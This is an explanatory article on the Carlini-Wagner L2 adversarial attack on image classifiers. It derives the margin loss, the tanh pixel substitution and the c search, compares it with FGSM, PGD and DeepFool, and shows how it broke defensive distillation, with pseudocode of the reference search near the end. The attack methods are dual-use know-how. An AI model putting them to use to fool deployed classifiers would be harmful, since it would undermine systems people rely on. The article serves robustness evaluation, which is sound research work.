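# The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack and its one-step version

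## Adversarial examples, logits and two kinds of attack

The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack is an algorithm for finding the smallest change to an input that makes a neural network misclassify it. Carlini and Wagner (2016) developed it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* to test how well image classifiers withstand deliberate tampering. The attack treats the task as an optimisation problem and takes thousands of gradient steps per image, which is slow for a test set of thousands of images. Researchers have therefore shortened it in several ways, and the shortest versions take only one gradient step.

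An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Some of their experiments used MNIST, a standard set of greyscale handwritten digits. Deliberate changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% of them still got the right label. The direction of a change evidently matters far more than its size. An attack is an algorithm that finds a damaging direction.

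Attacks that use gradients need white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the network's architecture and every parameter, and can compute how each output responds to each pixel. Real attackers often know less, but a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands those attackers. Carlini and Wagner call the assumption of full knowledge realistic, because an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute, attack it, and try the resulting images on the original. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) adds a principle from cryptography, that nobody should count on keeping a defence's design secret.

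In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, such as making the network read a 3 as an 8, while in an untargeted attack any wrong label will do. The untargeted goal is easier in principle, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one. However, Carlini and Wagner describe the untargeted attack as a substitute that requires less computation but is often less accurate than attacking every wrong class in turn and keeping the result closest to the original input.

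### Logits, softmax and the size of a change

Before a classifier reports probabilities it computes one raw score per class, the logit Z_i. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(Z_i) / Σ_j exp(Z_j)

If three classes have logits 4, 2 and 1, the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 64.7, so the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network picks the class with the largest logit, which always has the largest probability. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If the class with logit 4 is the true one, an untargeted attacker has to close a gap of 2, while an attacker targeting the class with logit 1 has to close a gap of 3.

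"Slightly" needs a number as well. Write δ for the perturbation, the pixel-by-pixel difference between the changed image and the original, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of δ, and the L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

In a four-pixel image, changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an L2 norm of √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2 and an L∞ norm of 0.1. Changing only one pixel, by 0.2, gives 0.2 in both norms. The two perturbations are the same size in L2, but an L∞ limit of 0.1 would rule out the second. On a full MNIST digit of 784 pixels, a shift of 0.1 everywhere has an L2 norm of 2.8. A limit on perturbation size therefore means little unless its norm is given. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which norm is best because, they argue, none matches human perception perfectly.

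### Minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark that covers 102 attack implementations, sort gradient-based attacks into two families. A minimum-norm attack searches for the nearest misclassified input:

minimise ‖δ‖, subject to: the model misclassifies x + δ, and every pixel of x + δ stays between 0 and 1

A fixed-budget attack starts from a limit ε and searches for any misclassified input within it. Usually it does so by making a loss L, a measure of how badly the model does on the true label y, as large as possible:

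maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to: ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and every pixel of x + δ stays between 0 and 1

The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack is a minimum-norm attack. Researchers usually report the results of minimum-norm attacks as a mean or median distance, and those of fixed-budget attacks as robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the attack at a given ε.

The minimum distances contain the answer to every fixed-budget question in the same norm. Let d*(x) be the true distance from x to the nearest misclassified input. No adversarial example lies within ε of x exactly when d*(x) is greater than ε, so

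ideal robust accuracy at ε = share of test inputs with d*(x) > ε

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, call this function of ε the robustness-perturbation curve. Suppose five test images have distances 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4, where 0 marks an image that the model gets wrong without any perturbation. Robust accuracy is then 80% at ε = 0, 60% at ε = 0.4, 40% at ε = 0.5, and 0% from ε = 1.4 onwards. The median distance, 0.5, is the smallest ε at which the model misclassifies at least half the images under attack.

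Drawing the whole curve with a fixed-budget attack takes more work, because a robust accuracy of 40% at ε = 0.5 gives only one point on it. Carlini and colleagues point out that an evaluator must rerun the attack at each ε or do a binary search over ε for each image, whereas a minimum-norm attack runs once and produces a list of distances that can be sorted to give the curve.

Two models can rank differently at different values of ε, since their curves may cross. Scionis and colleagues varied ε for the defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models at one fixed ε per norm. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, 17 defences moved by at least five places under the L2 norm.

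### The L-BFGS attack, FGSM and PGD

The minimum-norm question is the older of the two. Szegedy and colleagues posed it in 2013 in its targeted form: given an image x and a wrong label t, find the smallest δ such that the network assigns t to x + δ and the pixels stay in range. The condition on the label is awkward for an optimiser, because a label is either right or wrong and offers no slope to follow. They replaced it with a penalty:

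minimise c·‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t), subject to: every pixel of x + δ stays between 0 and 1

The loss falls as the network moves towards label t. The constant c sets the rate of exchange between the two terms. With c too high, the perturbation stays small and the label does not change; with c too low, the label changes but the perturbation is larger than it had to be. Szegedy and colleagues therefore searched over c, and for each value solved the problem with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that in its box-constrained form accepts upper and lower limits on every variable. The procedure would be exact if the loss were convex. For neural networks it is an approximation. (Here c multiplies the distance. Carlini and Wagner put their c on the loss instead, so raising it has the opposite effect.)

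Solving an optimisation problem for every image was expensive. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a fixed-budget attack under the L∞ norm that consists of one formula:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The gradient g = ∇ₓL(x, y) gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter, and the sign function keeps only whether each rate is positive or negative. The formula comes from approximating the loss as linear near x, so that L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + Σ gᵢδᵢ. If no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, the sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, which raises the approximated loss by ε · Σ|gᵢ|.

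That sum grows with the number of pixels, while the L∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε. Suppose the gap between two logits were a linear function of 784 pixels, with weights of average size 0.05. A perturbation of 0.1 per pixel could then shift the gap by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.9, enough to overturn the gap of 2 in the earlier example. Goodfellow and colleagues considered this accumulation of small effects the main reason adversarial examples exist. FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a linear model with two classes. In a deep network, it relies on a linear approximation that can fail before the step reaches ε. The targeted variant subtracts the sign of the gradient of the target label's loss, because the attacker wants that loss to fall.

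Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single long step with many short ones and computes a fresh gradient each time:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. Under an L∞ limit, this means clipping each pixel so that it lies within ε of its original value and between 0 and 1. With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, a pixel that starts at its original value reaches the limit after four steps in the same direction. Later steps can still move a pixel back if its gradient changes sign, which FGSM cannot do because it takes only one step. Each step requires one gradient evaluation, meaning one forward and one backward pass through the model for one image, while FGSM needs only one evaluation in total.

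In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much PGD misses by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better, though they allowed that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist. PGD became a common way to measure robustness, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) credits Mądry and colleagues with popularising robust accuracy as a model's accuracy under a fixed-step PGD attack.

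### Attacks as upper bounds

Accuracy under PGD can be higher than the ideal robust accuracy defined above. If an attack finds a misclassified input at distance 0.5, the nearest one is at most 0.5 away, but it could be closer. If an attack finds none within ε, that doesn't prove none exists, since a better attack might find one. The true distances d*(x) are impractical to compute for most networks, so evaluators use the distances their attack found, which are equal or larger. Every attack therefore gives an upper bound on robustness, which is looser when the attack is weaker.

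In the five-image example, if a weaker attack finds distances of 0.6 and 1.2 where the true values are 0.5 and 0.9, measured robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 rises from 40% to 60%, even though the model is the same.

Ordinary test accuracy has no such bias, because a random sample of test images is as likely to overestimate accuracy as to underestimate it. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) reran published robustness evaluations with stronger attacks to measure how large the error can be. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from 75% accuracy to under 10%, and one defence for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fell from 75% to 0%. A CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues showed no comparable drop. Its original accuracy was 47%, and the new bound was "below 47%". The original scores had therefore ranked the other CIFAR-10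 defence well above a model that proved much harder to break.

A strong attack overestimates the minimum distance by much less, at least where this can be checked. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) ran an L∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack on an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, then used a formal verifier to find the true minimum distance. In the 38 of 90 cases where the verifier finished, the attack's mean distance was 0.042 and the true mean was 0.038. In many instances, however, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the distance the attack had found. The 38 cases also had smaller distances than the full set, and such a small network is a poor guide to modern ones, which are far too large for this kind of proof.

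Without a proof, an evaluator can tighten the bound by running several attacks and keeping the best result for each image. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, explains why the best attack must be chosen separately for each image. If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the test set, its accuracy is 50% under either attack alone, even though every image can be attacked successfully. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, applies this idea with four attacks at a fixed ε. An evaluator can also test the attack itself. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes altering a defence so that it is certain to have adversarial examples, then running the original attack on it. If the attack finds none, its failure on the unaltered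 defence is little evidence of robustness.

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner saw two ways to evaluate a network's robustness, by proving a lower bound or by attacking the network to get an upper bound. Proofs were hard, and all attempts had relied on approximations. Attacks were practical, but an attack that often fails gives a bound too loose to use. Defensive distillation, a training method, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. This could mean that the network had almost no adversarial examples nearby, or that the existing attacks could not find them. Carlini and Wagner set out to build attacks strong enough to determine which was true, and suggested that designers of later defences try those attacks before trusting their own work.

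## What the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack minimises

Carlini and Wagner started from the targeted problem that Szegedy and colleagues had posed three years earlier. Write C(x + δ) for the label the network assigns and t for the wrong label the attacker wants:

minimise ‖δ‖₂, subject to: C(x + δ) = t, and every pixel of x + δ stays between 0 and 1

Earlier attacks had replaced the condition on the label with a training loss, most often cross-entropy, which is −log p_t for label t. Carlini and Wagner tried seven replacements and chose a loss computed from logits. Later authors borrowed this loss more often than any other part of the attack.

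### From a label to a penalty

The replacement has to be a function f that varies gradually with the image and carries the same information as the label:

C(x + δ) = t exactly when f(x + δ) ≤ 0

Minimising ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) ≤ 0 is then equivalent to the original problem, because the same images satisfy both constraints. The advantage of using f is that its value varies among unsuccessful images, so its gradient can guide the search towards a successful one.

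As in the L-BFGS attack, a penalty then takes the place of the constraint:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), subject to: every pixel of x + δ stays between 0 and 1

Squaring the norm does not change which perturbation is smallest, and unlike the plain norm, the square has a well-defined gradient at δ = 0, where the search begins. The penalty constant c is the positive weight on f. Carlini and Wagner call the two problems equivalent, meaning that for some c, the best solution to the second is also the best solution to the first. That c differs from image to image and they have no formula for it, so the attack must search for it.

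### The margin loss and the confidence κ

For f, the attack uses the gap between logits. Write u for the margin, the lead that the strongest other class still has over the target:

u(x′) = max{ Z_i(x′) : i ≠ t } − Z_t(x′)

f(x′) = max( u(x′), −κ )

If the logits are 4, 2 and 1 and the third class is the target, u is 3. It is 0 when the target's logit equals the largest other logit, and negative when the target's logit is larger. The number κ, zero or larger, is the confidence the attacker wants. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 by default, so f falls with u until both reach 0, then stays at 0 when u is negative.

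This flat stretch is useful because it leaves the optimiser with only the distance to reduce once the network assigns the target label and the loss reaches zero, as Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) note in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*. Cross-entropy keeps falling as p_t rises from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99, so part of the perturbation goes into raising the network's confidence in a label it has already assigned, which a minimum-norm attack doesn't need.

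The margin loss also depends on only two logits at a time, the target's and the largest of the others. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) chooses it over cross-entropy for this reason, explaining that the gradient concentrates on the boundary between the two leading classes.

In an untargeted attack, the margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, Z_y − max{ Z_i : i ≠ y }, and the search ends when any other class's logit exceeds the true class's. Carlini and Wagner's 2016 experiments used targeted attacks, but the rest of the derivation is the same for both.

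When κ is above 0, the loss keeps falling until the target's logit leads the runner-up's by κ. Because softmax probabilities depend exponentially on logits, this lead makes the target e^κ times as probable as the runner-up, about 148 times for κ = 5 and about 485 million times for κ = 20. A larger lead requires a larger perturbation, but it helps the adversarial example transfer, meaning that it also works against a network other than the one used to compute it. An image that barely crosses one network's boundary may well lie on the correct side of another's. To test this, Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data, attacked the first, and tried the results on the second. The share that transferred rose roughly linearly as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%.

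### A linear example

The role of c is easiest to see in a case small enough to solve by hand. Take an image with two pixels, ignore the limits on pixel values, and suppose that the margin is exactly linear:

u(δ) = 4 − (3δ₁ + 4δ₂)

The margin starts at 4 and falls fastest in the direction g = (3, 4), whose length is 5. With κ = 0, the attack minimises

δ₁² + δ₂² + c · max( 4 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂, 0 )

As long as the margin is positive, the gradient of this expression is 2δ − cg. Setting it to zero gives δ = (c/2)g, and substituting that into the margin leaves u = 4 − 12.5c. The perturbation therefore grows in proportion to c, and the margin reaches zero at

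c = 2u/‖g‖² = 8/25 = 0.32

If c is smaller, the attack fails even when the optimiser finds the minimum. With c = 0.2, the minimum is at δ = (0.3, 0.4), a perturbation of length 0.5 that leaves a margin of 1.5, so the image keeps its original label. The objective there is 0.25 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.55, which is lower than the 0.64 for the nearest successful perturbation.

At c = 0.32 the minimum reaches the boundary:

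δ = u·g/‖g‖² = 4 × (3, 4)/25 = (0.48, 0.64), of length u/‖g‖ = 0.8

Increasing c further leaves this minimum at the boundary. A larger δ would increase the distance term without reducing the loss, and a smaller δ would increase the loss term by more than it reduced the distance term. With κ = 1 the margin must fall to −1, which requires a perturbation of length (4 + 1)/5 = 1.0 and a c of at least 0.4.

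In this example, the margin loss gives the nearest point for any c from 0.32 upwards, but cross-entropy gives it for only one value of c. With two classes, the cross-entropy of the target is log(1 + e^u). If it replaces the margin loss, c = 0.64 gives the same perturbation of length 0.8, but c = 10 gives one of length 1.37, because cross-entropy continues to fall beyond the boundary.

On a real network, setting c too high can make the perturbation larger than necessary, even with the margin loss. Carlini and Wagner varied c from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded; above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations grew larger. They explain that when c is large, the first steps follow whatever direction reduces f fastest, and the distance term has almost no effect. In the linear example that direction leads straight to the nearest boundary point, but in a network it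 changes along the way, so the search may cross the boundary in one place and settle there even though a closer crossing exists elsewhere. Carlini and Wagner therefore use the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. The resulting distance was within 5% of the distance from the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

Many real networks resemble the linear case locally. They use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged, and their logits are exactly linear within each of many small regions. Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, use this structure to prove that a successful attack with κ = 0 converges to a stationary point on the class boundary, provided the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. At a stationary point the pulls of the two terms cancel, as they do at (0.48,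 0.64), but a network's boundary can have many such points, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the attack finds the nearest one.

Because the attack minimises the size of the perturbation, an attacked image lies almost exactly on a decision boundary. A second attack therefore needs only a tiny perturbation to change its label again, while an original image usually needs a much larger one. Rottmann and colleagues used the size of the perturbation a new attack needs to separate attacked images from originals. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, their detector ranked an attacked image as more likely to be attacked than an original up to 99.73% of the time.

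The formula u·g/‖g‖² is also the core of DeepFool, an untargeted attack that treats the network as linear, steps to the boundary this implies, and repeats until the label changes. DeepFool stops as soon as it succeeds, while the Carlini-Wagner attack keeps reducing the distance. When Carlini and Wagner compared DeepFool with their attack on the easiest wrong class for each image, DeepFool's mean L2 distance was 2.11 on MNIST and 0.85 on CIFAR-10, against 1.36 and 0.17 for theirs.

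### Keeping the pixels in range

The remaining constraint is that each pixel must stay within its valid range. Most optimisers for neural networks, unlike box-constrained L-BFGS, cannot enforce this directly, so Carlini and Wagner tried three ways of enforcing it.

The simplest way to keep pixels in the valid range is projection, which clips them after every step, as PGD does. This can interfere with optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps, because clipping changes the image outside the optimiser's own update. A second method puts the clipping inside the loss, replacing f(x + δ) with f(clip(x + δ)), and leaves δ unconstrained. If a pixel rises well above 1, however, small changes to it no longer affect f, so the gradient of f for that pixel is zero even if lowering it might help.

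The third method changes the variable. Instead of δ, the attack optimises an unrestricted number w for each pixel and computes the pixel from it:

x′ = (tanh(w) + 1)/2

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, maps any real number to a value between −1 and 1, so x′ always lies between 0 and 1. A w of 0 gives a mid-grey pixel of 0.5, a w of 1 gives 0.88 and a w of 3 gives 0.998. The attack therefore needs no clipping and can use any optimiser, although a step of a given size in w hardly changes a pixel that is already nearly black or white. Exactly black or white pixels would need an infinite w, so the attack widens the range slightly.

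With this substitution, the complete objective is

minimise over w: ‖ (tanh(w) + 1)/2 − x ‖₂² + c · f( (tanh(w) + 1)/2 )

where f is the margin loss. Carlini and Wagner minimise it with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size for each variable from running averages of past gradients. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum produced solutions of the same quality, but Adam reached them much sooner.

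The solution is a set of real numbers, while a stored image has whole-number brightness levels from 0 to 255. Most earlier attacks ignored the difference, which was harmless when each pixel changed by 10% of its range. The Carlini-Wagner attack makes changes so small that rounding can undo them. Carlini and Wagner round every pixel to the nearest level and, if the image no longer fools the network, change one pixel at a time until it does. They count an attack as successful only if the image still fools the network after rounding.

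### Seven losses and three ways of handling the range

Carlini and Wagner tested every combination of seven losses and three range methods on 1,000 MNIST instances, choosing c for each by binary search. In the definitions below, p_t is the target's probability, v is the largest other probability minus p_t, u is the logit margin, and softplus(a) = log(1 + e^a) is a smooth version of max(a, 0). The results are for targets drawn at random from the wrong labels. Each cell gives the mean L2 distance over successful attacks, followed by the success rate.

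| Loss, as printed | tanh | Clipping inside the loss | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 = 1 − cross-entropy of t | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| f2 = max(v, 0) | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| f3 = softplus(v) − log 2 | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| f4 = max(0.5 − p_t, 0) | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| f5 = −log(2p_t − 2) | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
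| f6 = max(u, 0) | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| f7 = softplus(u) − log 2 | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

Among the losses that succeeded every time, the logit margin f6, which is the final loss with κ = 0, had the smallest mean distance. Its smooth version f7 was almost as good. With f6, projection did slightly better than the tanh substitution, at 3.41 against 3.47, so the substitution was not what made the attack strong. With the better losses, clipping inside the loss increased the distance by about 20%. The range method therefore matters somewhat, but tanh and projection are practically interchangeable here.

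The mean distances are misleading for losses that often failed, because they include only successful attacks. With tanh, f2's mean of 3.22 is lower than f6's 3.47, but f2 succeeded on only 44% of instances, presumably the easier ones. On the hardest target for each image, f2's mean fell to 2.93 while its success rate fell to 18%. The margin loss still succeeded every time on those targets, and its mean rose to 6.03, as expected for a harder task.

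Carlini and Wagner write that cross-entropy performed worst of the seven losses and that the best and worst differed by a factor of three, but their figures don't fit this well. Cross-entropy succeeded on every instance, at distances about a quarter larger than those of the margin loss, while f2, f3 and f4 failed on between 26% and 56% of instances. An attack that fails on half the images is surely worse than one that overestimates the distance by a quarter. The margin loss is better than cross-entropy, but only modestly so on an ordinary MNIST network.

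Two of the formulas also cannot be what Carlini and Wagner ran, because they break the rule that f ≤ 0 exactly when the network assigns t. As printed, f1 is at or below zero when the cross-entropy is at least 1, which means that p_t is at most 0.37. Minimising it would push the image away from the target, so the sign is probably a slip. The formula for f5 takes the logarithm of 2p_t − 2, which is never positive because no probability exceeds 1. The obvious repair, −log(2p_t), is cross-entropy minus a constant and should have given the same results as cross-entropy, yet f5 did clearly better. It is hard to say what f5 was. (A smaller problem affects f4, which requires p_t to reach 0.5, although with ten classes the target can win with less.)

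These distances can be compared only with one another. In the paper's main results, the L2 attack has a mean distance of 1.76 on MNIST with random targets, about half the 3.47 in this comparison, and Carlini and Wagner do not explain the difference. They add that the losses ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10, but give no figures.

### Why no single c suits some losses

Carlini and Wagner attribute these differences to the size of gradients. The attack holds c fixed during each descent, so c can balance the two terms only if the gradient of f stays roughly the same size from the original image to the boundary.

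Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from each of the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10 to its adversarial example. The target class's logit changed almost linearly along this line, with a correlation above 0.9. The target's probability is a softmax of the logits, so it follows an S-shaped curve along the same line, nearly flat near the original image and steep near the boundary.

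The gradient of f4 is that of p_t with the sign reversed. The paper reports that its average size is 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth, near the original image and 2⁻¹, or one half, at the closest adversarial example. If the distance term is the plain norm, a small first move lowers the objective only when c exceeds 1 divided by the gradient's size, which here is about a million. (With the squared norm, any c produces some movement, but it stalls at a distance of c/2 times the gradient's size, so c must be about as large to move the image appreciably.) With c that large, the loss term has a slope of about half a million near the boundary, while the distance term has a slope of 1. The search therefore takes the steepest way across, and the distance term has almost no effect on its direction. When Carlini and Wagner let c range from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, the average value for f4 was indeed 10⁶.

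This explains f2, f3 and f4 well, since all three are built from probabilities. Carlini and Wagner apply the same argument to cross-entropy, but it does not hold there, because cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of p_t and the logarithm undoes the flattening. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the logit of class j is p_j for every class other than the target, and p_t − 1 for the target. If the logits are 40, 20 and 10 and the third class is the target, the probabilities are almost exactly 1, 0 and 0, and the derivatives are about 1, 0 and −1, the same as those of the margin loss.

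Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) state as a theorem in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* that, when the network confidently assigns an image to some class r, the gradient of the target's cross-entropy is approximately the gradient of Z_r minus the gradient of Z_t. This gradient shrinks only as the network becomes confident in the target. The shrinking limits cross-entropy when the attacker wants a large κ, but it should not stop an attack from starting. In the MNIST comparison, cross-entropy never failed.

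Ozbulak and colleagues also found cases where cross-entropy does better. They attacked the ResNet-50 image classifier on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, adding a fixed amount of perturbation at each step. Cross-entropy reached the target label after 55 steps on average, compared with 95 for a version of the margin loss with κ = 20, and it used the least total L2 perturbation of the losses they tested. Their procedure has no distance term and no search over c, so it measures how quickly each gradient leads to the target label. It doesn't show which loss would find the smallest perturbation in a full minimum-norm search.

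In an untargeted attack, however, the attacker tries to raise the cross-entropy of the true label y, whose derivative with respect to Z_y is p_y − 1. For logits of 40, 20 and 10 with the first class true, that is about −0.000000002. The gradient shrinks as p_y approaches 1, while the margin loss still has derivatives of 1 and −1. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) gives vanishing cross-entropy gradients as the motivation for the Carlini-Wagner loss, which is right for untargeted attacks.

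### Defensive distillation

Very large logits turn a small gradient into one that is exactly zero, and defensive distillation produces very large logits. The method relies on a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit by T before taking exponentials:

p_i = exp(Z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(Z_j/T)

A high temperature brings the probabilities closer together. The defender first trains a network at a high T and records its output probabilities for every training image, so a handwritten 7 might get the label "80% a seven, 20% a one". The defender then trains a second network of the same size on these soft labels at the same T, and sets T back to 1 after training. Papernot and McDaniel, in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), describe this last step as a way to increase the confidence of the network's predictions.

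During training, the second network has to produce logits about T times larger than usual to offset the division by T, and they stay large when the division is removed. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the sum of the logits' absolute values on MNIST averaged 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

Multiplying the logits 4, 2 and 1 by 100 reduces the second class's probability to about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the probabilities as exactly 1, 0 and 0. Any gradient that passes through them is also zero. This affects even targeted cross-entropy, whose gradient would not vanish in exact arithmetic, because the program cannot recover p_t after rounding it to zero. Carlini and Wagner found that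 L-BFGS with cross-entropy made no progress on distilled networks and stopped. It worked when they either divided the logits by T before the softmax or replaced cross-entropy with the margin loss.

The margin loss uses the logits directly, without a softmax. Rescaling the logits doesn't move the boundary between classes, so the smallest successful perturbation stays the same. In the linear example, multiplying the logits by 100 turns u into 400 and g into (300, 400), but the smallest successful perturbation, u·g/‖g‖², is still (0.48, 0.64). Only the threshold for c changes, from 0.32 to 0.0032, and an attack that searches for c adjusts to the new scale.

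Carlini and Wagner tested whether distillation did anything beyond rescaling by training distilled networks at T = 100, the setting previously found most effective, and running the L2 attack on them. The attack succeeded on every image. The table gives the mean L2 distances. For each image, the easiest and hardest targets are those that needed the smallest and largest perturbations.

| Target | MNIST, standard | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, distilled |
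|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 1.36 | 1.7 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Random | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Hardest | 2.60 | 2.9 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. The MNIST results support this conclusion, since the distances rose by 12% to 25%. On CIFAR-10 the distances roughly doubled, which is a larger effect than the text suggests, though a distance of 0.60 spread over a whole colour photograph is still very small. On both datasets, every image tested still had adversarial examples close to it.

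Raising the temperature T made older attacks fail without moving the decision boundary. In the original evaluation of the defence, attack success on MNIST fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. But when Carlini and Wagner trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and ran the L2 attack, the correlation between temperature and mean distance was −0.05. Researchers now attribute the older attacks' failure to gradient masking, in which the gradients do not guide an attack to adversarial examples that exist nearby.

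Two further results support that reading. The attack in the original evaluation, which changes a few pixels as much as possible, succeeded on 0.45% of images at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner modified this attack by dividing the logits by T and making two other small changes. It then succeeded on 96.4% of images, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. An attacker can also avoid using the distilled network's gradients by computing high-confidence adversarial examples on an ordinary network. On MNIST, such examples transferred to a distilled network, although transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40, twice the confidence required for an undistilled network.

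FGSM also fails on distilled networks because the gradients are zero. Dividing the logits by T repaired L-BFGS, so it ought to repair FGSM too. It did not, and Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain why.

These results all date from 2016 and concern small convolutional networks, one of which classified only 80% of CIFAR-10 correctly. They settle the case of defensive distillation but provide little evidence about later defences. The numerical problem can also occur without a defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary classifiers to tell filled bubbles on voting ballots from empty ones, a task so easy that some of the networks assigned probabilities of exactly 1 and 0. They ran PGD with cross-entropy on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles. The first gradient was exactly zero for all 1,000 images on a small residual network, and for all 500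 filled bubbles on a three-layer convolutional network. Mahmood and colleagues overcame the problem with a loss based on the difference between the two logits, which they describe as an untargeted version of Carlini and Wagner's.

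## The iterative search and its cost on a full test set

The right penalty constant c differs from image to image, and for any c an optimiser takes many small steps to reach the minimum. The L2 attack therefore runs two nested loops. The outer loop tries values of c, and for each value the inner loop runs Adam, starting from the original image.

### The reference algorithm

Carlini (2016), in *l2_attack.py*, wrote the search as a short Python script. For a single image x it works as follows, with f again standing for the margin loss:

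```
w0    = the w that reproduces the original image x
c     = 0.001
lower = 0,  upper = 10^10
best  = none

repeat for 9 values of c:
    w = w0, and clear Adam's running averages
    repeat up to 10,000 times:
        x' = (tanh(w) + 1)/2
        compute the logits at x' and the gradient of ||x' - x||^2 + c*f(x')
        if x' succeeds and is closer to x than best:  best = x'
        move w by one Adam step, learning rate 0.01
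    if any step succeeded at this c:
        upper = c
        c = (lower + upper)/2
    else:
        lower = c
        if no c has succeeded yet:  c = 10*c
        otherwise:                  c = (lower + upper)/2

return best
```

Each inner-loop step requires one gradient evaluation. Checking for success adds almost no computation, because the forward pass needed for the gradient also produces the logits. The script returns the successful image closest to the original, from any step at any c, so this image need not come from the last run or the smallest c. If no step succeeds, the script returns a uniform mid-grey image. An evaluator who checks only whether the model misclassifies the returned image could count this failure as a success, so the evaluator also needs to check the image's distance from the original.

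In the two-pixel example from the previous section, the attack needed a c of at least 0.32. If Adam finds the minimum each time, the outer loop tries nine values of c: 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1, 0.55, 0.325, 0.2125, 0.269 and 0.297. The first three fail, the next three succeed, and the last three fail. The smallest successful c is less than 2% above the threshold, which is close enough. But six of the nine runs produce no adversarial example, and they take as much computation as the other three.

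The attack restarts the optimisation for each new c from the original image, with Adam's averages cleared. In their L0 attack, which minimises the number of changed pixels, Carlini and Wagner started each round from the previous solution, which greatly reduced the number of steps. They don't say why the L2 attack works differently. Plausibly, it's because a solution found with a large c may cross the decision boundary at a poor point, and a search started there might get stuck.

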